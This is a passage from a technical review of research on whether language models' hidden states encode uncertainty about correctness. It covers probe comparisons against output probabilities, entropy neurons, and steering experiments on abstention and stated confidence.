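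*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes the opposite, that models contain a correctness signal they do not express. Its internal probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, while methods that use only the model's output had 0.44 to 0.64. High scores alone cannot settle the dispute, because a probe for recall would also score well wherever most errors come from missing knowledge.

In Cheang and colleagues' results on associated errors, the last-token probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral, while the answer's probability did no better than chance. This could mean the hidden states contain some information about truth beyond recall.

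But the way they sorted the errors allows another explanation. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while many correct answers fall below that average. A probe could partly separate the two groups by detecting unusually strong dependence on the subject, without any information about truth. The same sorting probably selects errors that the model makes confidently, since blocking the subject changes a concentrated prediction more than a spread-out one. That would help explain why answer probability fails on them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers with equal dependence on the subject and equal output confidence.

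## What hidden states add to the output probabilities

A probe on hidden states may predict which answers are wrong only because it recovers the model's output confidence. The model calculates its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state, and the states a few layers earlier contain much of the information that determines them. If a probe ranks answers with an AUROC of 0.85 and the probability of the answer does equally well, the probe may add no information beyond that probability.

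The hidden state may also have added something, because two scores with the same AUROC can catch different errors. Adding it to a predictor that already has the output features would settle this, but the studies of attention patterns lacked such a test. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalizes the method, and *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) applies such a test to cybersecurity questions. On multiple-choice questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B, the output features had an AUROC of 0.820, the hidden state 0.829, and both together 0.849. The hidden state therefore added 0.029 to the AUROC of the output features, although the separate scores differ by only 0.009.

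### What each step discards

Liang and colleagues distinguish four places to look for uncertainty: the outputs of individual components, the hidden state, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. Each one determines the next, so each step can lose information but cannot add any.

The hidden state is the sum of everything the model's components have added, so it does not record whether the added values conflicted. The same is true of the average that a single attention head computes. Converting the hidden state to token probabilities discards its length and, in some models, the average of its coordinates. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer.

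At the last layer, the step from hidden state to token probabilities loses very little information because, as Liang and colleagues note, the matrix that turns the normalised state into token scores usually preserves that state. Someone with the model's weights and the complete list of next-token probabilities could therefore reconstruct almost the entire state. If a probe does much better than the output, there must be another reason. The probe may read an earlier layer, whose contents later layers have changed, or the researchers may have compared it with only a summary of the output, such as entropy. A hidden state can reveal which answer the model prefers, but entropy can't. For example, output entropy is the same whether a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.2, or the reverse.

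A hidden state can also contain information that a simple probe can't extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Similarly, suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and an answer is right whenever the two match. A linear probe on these coordinates does no better than chance. If a feed-forward layer then writes their product into a third coordinate, a linear probe can predict perfectly whether the answer is right, even though the layer has added no information. So a simple probe can do better on a later layer than on an earlier one.

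### Adding one set of features at a time

Liang and colleagues measured how much each step matters for predicting correct answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the base model and Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions. They drew 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA (which asks about named entities) and MMLU.

They started with eight features that describe the meanings of 20 sampled answers, including semantic entropy. They then added ten summaries of the token probabilities, such as average entropy and the average probability of the most likely token. After that, they added the hidden state at the last token of the answer, taken from layer 17 and compressed to 128 numbers for Qwen and 512 for Llama. Last, they added the size of each layer's update, attention entropy, and the division of attention between prompt and answer. The table gives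 the AUROC of a probe trained after each addition, so every column also includes the features in the columns to its left.

| Dataset | Model | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden state | + component features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA | Qwen base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| PopQA | Llama Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
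| TriviaQA | Qwen Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA | Llama Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| MMLU | Qwen Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU | Qwen base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU | Llama Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Adding the hidden state helped most for Qwen Instruct on PopQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.965. The share of pairs of right and wrong answers that the probe ranks in the wrong order fell from 7.1% to 3.5%. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose only from 0.894 to 0.899. Most of the other gains are about as small, and some could be due to chance. For comparison, Li, Ma and Wang's confidence interval for Qwen, based on 1,750 multiple-choice questions, is ±0.01.

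The base version of Qwen gained much less than the Instruct version, so Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. But the hidden state may also reveal the subject of the question or the answer itself, and none of the 18 output features includes either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* included features of the prompt in its comparison, and found that the hidden state performed slightly better overall but 2.5 percentage points worse on questions about obscure subjects.

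Adding the component features changed the AUROC by between −0.005 and +0.009. Attention may still add information, because Liang and colleagues pooled the attention features and so lost the differences between heads that classifiers such as Head Entropy depend on.

They also examined the directions in the hidden state that have little effect on the token scores, which make up 145 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen Instruct. A probe on these directions alone predicted correctness well. But adding them to a probe on the rest of the state barely improved its predictions, so the rest of the state already contained the same information.

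### Confident errors and multiple choice

On open-ended questions, the hidden state helped most in detecting confident errors, which a warning based on output confidence would miss. This is partly expected, because output confidence can hardly rank answers that all have nearly the same confidence, so any other source of information has more to contribute. Confident errors were still hard to find, since every probe did worse as Liang and colleagues restricted the test to more confident answers.

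On MMLU, the hidden state changed the AUROC by between −0.003 and +0.004. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which limits the output to a single letter. Li, Ma and Wang found the opposite pattern with the same two Instruct models. On multiple-choice questions, the hidden state added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On an open-ended task that required recalling catalogue numbers of security weaknesses and attack techniques, it added 0.002 and 0.004.

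The format therefore can't be the whole explanation. How much the output features leave unexplained seems to matter more. In the recall task, an answer was wrong if it contained a catalogue number that doesn't exist. For Qwen, a predictor that used only the number had an AUROC of 0.983, which left little for the hidden state to improve.

Better output features can also reduce the apparent value of hidden states. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full text of the models' responses to the output features, the gain from hidden states for Llama on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.060 to 0.039. About a third of what the hidden state had seemed to add was also available from the text.

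*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a similar overlap in a model that runs its layers four times for each token. From the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of puzzles, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. The probe detected more than question difficulty, because it scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens also did about as well as the probe, which means that much of the information was in the visible text.

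### Predicting loss beyond output confidence

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studies single tokens instead of whole answers. It measures the loss on each token, which is $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss depends heavily on confidence, so Carmichael first fits a regression that predicts it from the highest next-token probability and the norm of the hidden state. The probe then has to predict whether the actual loss is above the regression's prediction.

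Suppose the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.6 at two places in a text, and the regression predicts a loss of 1.5 for both. At the first place, the most likely token comes next, and the loss is 0.5. At the second, a token with a probability of 0.01 comes next, and the loss is 4.6. The first place has the label 0 and the second has the label 1. Output confidence is the same at both, so a probe must use something else to tell them apart.

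Carmichael then calculates the partial correlation between the probe's score $x$ and the loss $y$, which measures how closely they are related after adjusting both for confidence $z$. With a single control variable, it is

$$\rho_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}.$$

For example, if the score and the loss correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.6 with low confidence, the partial correlation is $(0.5-0.36)/(1-0.36) \approx 0.22$. Carmichael computes the partial correlation on ranks and also controls for the length of the hidden state.

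In a stricter version of this test, Carmichael trains a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden state and also controls for its predictions. If the correlation remains, the probe has found information about the loss in a middle layer that this network did not recover from the last layer.

| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
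| Output confidence and hidden-state length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same plus output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
| Output confidence, length and last-layer network | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.043 |

Across 14 models, controlling for output confidence and length removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Carmichael describes this part as output confidence "in disguise". The percentage is only a rough guide because correlations don't divide neatly into shares, and it may understate how much of the correlation the whole output accounts for. In Qwen, these controls removed 63%, and adding output entropy raised this to 84%.

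A correlation that survives the last-layer control could still come from the output probabilities, because the network reduces the last hidden state to a single number, the loss it predicts. Two next-token distributions with the same expected loss can differ in how often the loss is high.

Carmichael also applied probes trained on Wikipedia text to question answering. The probe and output confidence each flagged the 20% of answers that they rated most doubtful. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, errors that only the probe flagged made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. Random flags might have done as well. For example, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct got 40% of the medical questions wrong, so flags based on output confidence would catch between 20% of its errors (if no better than chance) and 50% (if every flagged answer was wrong). Also flagging a random 20% of answers would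 catch a further 10% to 16% of its errors, compared with a further 13.4% for the probe. Carmichael acknowledges that the study has no random baseline for these datasets.

### Does architecture determine the signal?

In some models, hardly any correlation remained after controlling for confidence. The Pythia models all share nearly the same training procedure, and in six of the eight sizes the partial correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38. It was about 0.10 in the 410M and 1.4B models, and in a second 1.4B model trained on deduplicated data. These three models all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads. The best nonlinear probe raised the partial correlation for the 1.4B model only to 0.17, so the limits of a linear probe don't explain the difference.

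Saved copies from different stages of training show how the partial correlation changed:

| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal in the 1.4B model. The signal would also disappear if the model learned to express the same information in its output, because the probe targets loss that output confidence does not predict. The 1.4B model did end up predicting text better than the 1B model. Better prediction can't be the only cause, though, because the much larger 12B model kept a partial correlation of 0.24.

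The claim in Carmichael's title that architecture determines the signal is too strong. In the Pythia suite, the models with 24 layers are the only ones with 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effects of depth and head count. Carmichael reports a p-value of 0.036 because the two low-scoring sizes are the most extreme of 28 possible pairs. But two of those pairs share both a depth and a head count, so the chance that the lowest pair would share both is 7%. The table also shows that the sorting depends on when training stops. At step 64,000 the 1.4B model scored within the range of the other six sizes, and at step 16,000 the 1B model scored well below it.

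Comparisons between model families suggest that training matters too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden state size, but their partial correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe changes which architectures lose the signal, so it would be fairer to say that architecture and training together determine whether the signal is lost.

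The results also depend on the text used to train the probe. For Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia had a partial correlation of 0.191 on ordinary web pages, while one trained on web pages had −0.029. Carmichael worked alone, so a replication by another group would be valuable, and the published code should make one easier.

### Loss and correctness

Liang and colleagues predict whether an answer is correct, while Carmichael predicts whether a token will be more surprising than the output probabilities indicate. The two targets can differ considerably, because an unusual but harmless word has a high loss and a widely repeated falsehood can have a low one.

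Llama 3.1 8B has almost no signal about token loss by Carmichael's measure, but in Li, Ma and Wang's multiple-choice test, with response text included, its hidden states added more to the output probabilities than Qwen's did (0.039 against 0.028). A weak signal about token loss is therefore not good evidence that a model's hidden states lack information about correctness. Models with similar signals can also gain different amounts from their hidden states. Qwen2.5 7B scores 0.255 on Carmichael's measure before instruction tuning and 0.291 after, but in Liang and colleagues' tests only the tuned version gained much.

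The results on confident errors also seem to conflict, but the probes were trained on different targets. Carmichael trained probes to predict the model's loss on Wikipedia text, and they had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 on confident false answers in TruthfulQA. Liang and colleagues trained theirs on answers marked right or wrong, and found that hidden states helped most with confident errors.

Despite these differences, both studies find that much of what a probe detects is also available from the output, and that in some models the hidden state adds information. How much it adds depends on the model, the task and how fully the researchers have used the output, so neither study supports a general figure.

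### What a probe learns by itself

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict a word's part of speech. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. The language model had no reason to learn these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

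A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have done so largely by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and random accuracy selectivity, and prefer probes with high selectivity.

Researchers could check a correctness probe by randomly labelling each subject "right" or "wrong" and keeping that label for every question about the subject, in both the training and the test data. A high score would show that the probe can recognise subjects and remember their labels. This matters in Li, Ma and Wang's recall task, where the same catalogue numbers could appear in training and testing, and the number alone was nearly enough to predict an error.

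Carmichael ran a weaker check by shuffling the labels of individual tokens, which reduced the probe's partial correlation in GPT-2 from 0.292 to 0.014. This drop makes a chance result unlikely, but the check doesn't test whether the probe memorised words, because shuffling gives the same word different labels in different places.

Control tasks have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is too simple, since a lookup table of the training words can solve it. A control task also can't show whether the output probabilities already contain the information a probe finds. Carmichael's probe on GPT-2 easily beat shuffled labels, but 44% of its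 correlation with loss disappeared after controlling for output confidence.

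## Whether the model acts on the uncertainty it encodes

A probe can read a direction in the hidden state that no later part of the model uses. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) gives a clear example in Gemma 3 27B. When the model was asked to rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions, linear probes could predict the rating from hidden states at many positions in the prompt. But at some of those positions, such as the second token after the answer, changing the hidden state had no effect on the rating.

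To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. They can add a vector to the hidden state (steering), remove a component or fix it at its average (ablation), or copy a hidden state from one run into another (patching). A change in behaviour is not enough, because almost any large disturbance changes what a model writes. If adding a vector raises refusals from 20% to 90%, but random vectors of the same length raise them to 85%, the vector's direction explains little of the increase. A convincing intervention mainly changes confidence or abstention, has the opposite effect when reversed, has a much larger effect than random changes of the same size, and keeps the hidden state within its normal range.

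### Entropy neurons

The best-understood mechanism adjusts the model's output confidence in the last feed-forward layer. Each hidden unit, or neuron, in that layer adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. Their vectors are unusually long but hardly favour any token over another. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful.

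The output matrix of GPT-2 Small turns the 768 numbers of the hidden state into 50,257 token scores. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in the hidden state barely affect the matrix's output, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. However, the final normalisation, which comes before the output matrix, divides the hidden state by a number that grows with the state's length. An entropy neuron makes the state longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

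For example, suppose a hidden state has three coordinates and, for simplicity, normalisation divides it by its length. After normalisation, the score for "Canberra" is ten times the first coordinate and the score for "Sydney" is ten times the second. The output matrix gives the third no weight. Before normalisation, an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate.

| Entropy neuron | Hidden state | Length | Scores | Probabilities | Output entropy |
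|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 8.0 and 6.0 | 88% and 12% | 0.53 bits |
| Active | (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 3.1 and 2.3 | 68% and 32% | 0.90 bits |

"Canberra" is still the more likely token, but the model is less confident in it. In general, if the hidden state has length $r$ and the neuron adds a vector of length $n$ at right angles to it, every score shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+n^2}},$$

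which is 5/13 here.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by fixing each neuron at its average activation and measuring how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. In the example, a divisor fixed at 5 would leave the scores at 8 and 6, so the neuron would have no effect. Fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found similar neurons in four other model families, including Llama 2 7B.

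One of these neurons is especially active in repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice, the model could predict the second copy with high confidence. Capping the neuron's activation at its average over the first copy made the model even more confident, lowering its output entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

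The neuron's activity depends on attention heads that find the earlier copy of a passage and attend to the token that came next. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the first token instead, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in the first copy. So these heads both help the model predict the repeated token and activate a neuron that limits its confidence in that prediction. The neuron seems to respond to repetition, where overconfidence is risky, rather than to an estimate of whether this particular prediction is wrong. The researchers describe their evidence about what triggers the neuron as preliminary.

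### Token-frequency neurons and models without normalisation

A second group of neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues call token-frequency neurons, changes the model's confidence by adjusting each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's overall frequency. This moves the prediction towards the overall token frequencies or away from them. Without any information about the context, these frequencies would be the best prediction, with a high probability for "the" and a tiny one for "Canberra". In Pythia 410M, predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies when output entropy is higher.

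One of these neurons lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. This works because the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur in text. If "the" makes up 5% of text and the model gives it a probability of 8%, lowering its score moves the prediction closer to the word's actual frequency.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation, which entropy neurons depend on. While fine-tuning GPT-2 models, they replaced the divisor in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time. The models still predicted text almost as well as before. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons changed the loss of the original model but not that of the model without normalisation.

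The altered model was also overconfident. Its average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. (The paper prints the original's error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened them, and the entropy figures compare the altered model with one that had no extra fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues suspect further causes because the increase in overconfidence was so large.

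### Known and unknown names

Whether a model declines to answer depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. They looked for directions that were active for only one group. One direction was active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

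The researchers then asked the chat version of the two-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse almost every time. As a control, they steered with ten random directions from the same autoencoder at the same strength. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

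The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state. If such a vector is at right angles to the original state, the new state is $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$ times as long, and normalisation shrinks the original contents to 45% of their size. Such strong steering therefore weakens all the other information in the hidden state, much as an entropy neuron does. Comparison with random vectors of the same length controls for this, but it doesn't establish that the model ever reaches such a state by itself. The change to the weights is better evidence of normal use because it adds nothing to the hidden state.

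The unknown-name direction also affects recall. When Ferrando and colleagues added it, later attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attended less to that name. But when asked directly whether it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this preference only a little.

Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude, which declines to answer by default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a question about something the model knows activates features that inhibit this default, so the model answers. It can hallucinate if it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact asked for. This may be why the Llama model that Cheang and colleagues trained to decline questions still answered many of the questions that led to associated errors.

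A model's "I don't know" can reflect the role it is playing as well as what it knows. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes, describes a single case study in which a researcher told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It said it didn't know, although it normally answers correctly. Playing a child had strengthened the internal features that lead to "I don't know". A feature related to difficult problems also contributed. Strengthening that feature made the "preschooler" more likely to refuse to give the square root of 25, which it would otherwise answer.

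### Confidence and the decision to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B responded to general knowledge questions by choosing one of four answers or abstaining. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions on which that preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the resulting vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

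Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Adding the vector at full strength lowered the abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. The vector was never longer than 6% of the hidden state's typical length, so this intervention was much smaller than the one on known and unknown names.

It is less clear that the vector represents confidence. The researchers defined it by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so it might push the model directly towards or away from the "abstain" option. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from abstention to the real answers. But their measure of this shift includes the probability of the "abstain" option, which largely determines whether the model abstains. A vector built from questions with no option to abstain would be a cleaner test.

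Whatever the vector represents, it affects how often the model answers much more than how accurate its answers are. At one extreme, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the other, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If it gave the same answers to the questions it answered both times, it got about 51% of the additional ones right, so those were only a little harder for it.

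The study also told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold. Its confidence $C$, calculated from its token probabilities and calibrated on other questions, strongly predicted whether it answered. But the threshold $T$ at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time even when the instruction required only 46%. Confidence influenced its decisions, but not on the scale that the instruction specified.

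### How uncertain a model sounds

Models can also express doubt in words, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used a large language model to score how uncertain the answers of three smaller models sounded. For each model, they took the average hidden state for questions that received hesitant answers and subtracted the average for questions that received assertive ones. Adding this direction to the hidden states made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction derived from one trivia dataset also worked on two others.

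This direction controls how uncertain a model sounds, which can differ from how much its answers vary. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA. Ji and colleagues therefore steered the models to bring their verbal uncertainty closer to their semantic entropy. The table gives averages over three datasets.

| Share of questions | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after |
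|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| All wrong answers | 32.4% | 25.7% | 46.9% | 35.4% |
| Wrong answers stated confidently | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| Refusals | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |

In both models, about two thirds of the drop in confident errors came from fewer wrong answers, as refusals increased. The rest came from wrong answers that now expressed some doubt. The experiment shows that the models have an internal control for verbal uncertainty, but not that they normally set it according to how uncertain they are. The researchers supplied that link by measuring semantic entropy and steering accordingly.

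*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same separation in its method. It trains probes to predict how often a model gets a question right over 50 attempts, and uses separate steering vectors to change the confidence the model states.

### How a model arrives at a confidence rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated whether a model computes its confidence only when asked. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence on a scale that included "Almost certain". The hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request, which comes later. If the model uses confidence information stored there, it must have computed that information before the request.

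The researchers replaced the answer tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest rating. They then restored the original hidden state at the line break, one layer at a time, while leaving the answer corrupted. This recovered part of the original confidence, most around layer 25. Restoring the hidden state at the next token recovered almost none.

The line break might still contain general information about the answer rather than about confidence. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped hidden states between questions. When they inserted the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model's rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. As a control, they swapped states between questions with similar confidence, which changed the ratings less. The altered states differed from the originals no more than hidden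 states normally differ between questions. These experiments meet the conditions for causal evidence better than the steering studies do.

The stored signal contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the model's ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

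Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that the hidden state at the line break also predicts which errors a model will notice, even after accounting for its stated confidence. It also predicts which errors the model can correct. In a further intervention, this signal restored the model's ability to detect errors after the researchers corrupted the information about its answer.

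### Information the model leaves unused

Some interventions make a model's stated confidence more accurate by giving it information that it was not fully using. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) studies models that end their responses by saying "yes" or "no" to whether they are confident. It uses a probe to guide the rescaling of attention head outputs, aiming to correct "yes" reports when the model's answer is wrong. In Qwen3 4B, intervening at one token before the final "yes" or "no" corrected 70.2% of these wrong reports, and intervening at another corrected 80.6%, when those tokens could attend only to the prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, with access to the full context, the method corrected 9.5% of the wrong "yes" reports and made 0.7% of the correct ones wrong.

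*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) shifts hidden states along a direction learned from right and wrong answers. Doing this at a single layer was enough to improve both accuracy and calibration in three models. Results like these confirm that information about correctness is available and that later layers can respond to it. They also suggest that the models normally leave some of it unused, because otherwise there would have been little left to improve.

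*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines calibration layer by layer. It applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden state after each layer, as if the model stopped there. On multiple-choice questions, the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter, so an apparent change in confidence between the middle and upper layers may only mean that the model has begun to choose between the answers. To show that a direction in the upper layers corrects the model's confidence, researchers would have to alter that direction and check that calibration changes while the chosen answers mostly stay the same.

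### Null results and strong steering

Intervening on a signal the model uses can have no effect, because the same information may be available elsewhere. Suppose two directions contain copies of an uncertainty estimate, and a later layer responds to whichever is larger. Removing one copy doesn't change that layer's response, but removing both does.

Kumaran and colleagues found what looks like a case of confidence information reaching the final token by another route when one was blocked. In their original prompt, they stopped the final token from attending to the line break after the answer, and the confidence ratings hardly changed. But the prompt had more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the two positions, which could have carried the information. With a much shorter prompt, the same intervention changed up to 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention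 to a neighbouring token. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, the ratings also hardly changed when they replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average. They attribute this to copies of the confidence information in the model's written reasoning.

The same caution applies to Pythia-410M, where removing the axis that correlates with output entropy barely changed the accuracy of the model's uncertainty. Training a new probe after the ablation would help interpret this result, because if the probe could still recover the uncertainty, the ablation had left a copy of it elsewhere in the model.

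A weak effect can also come from a weak intervention. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 responded much less to steering than the other two models. They explain that its hidden states have larger norms, so a steering vector of fixed norm changes them proportionally less. Comparing models fairly requires scaling the vector to the norm of each model's hidden states.

But a longer vector can push the model into states it never reaches by itself, as the steering on unknown names may have done. Swapping in hidden states from other real questions reduces this risk.

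Even well-supported signals may not be parts of one general estimate of uncertainty. In one study, steering Gemma 3 27B just before it answered changed how often it abstained. In another, the same kind of intervention at that position had no effect on the confidence the model later stated, which depended instead on its activations at the line break after the answer. The studies used different prompts and steering vectors, so their results are not directly comparable. Researchers could test this directly by changing a single signal and measuring abstention, stated confidence and output entropy on the same questions.
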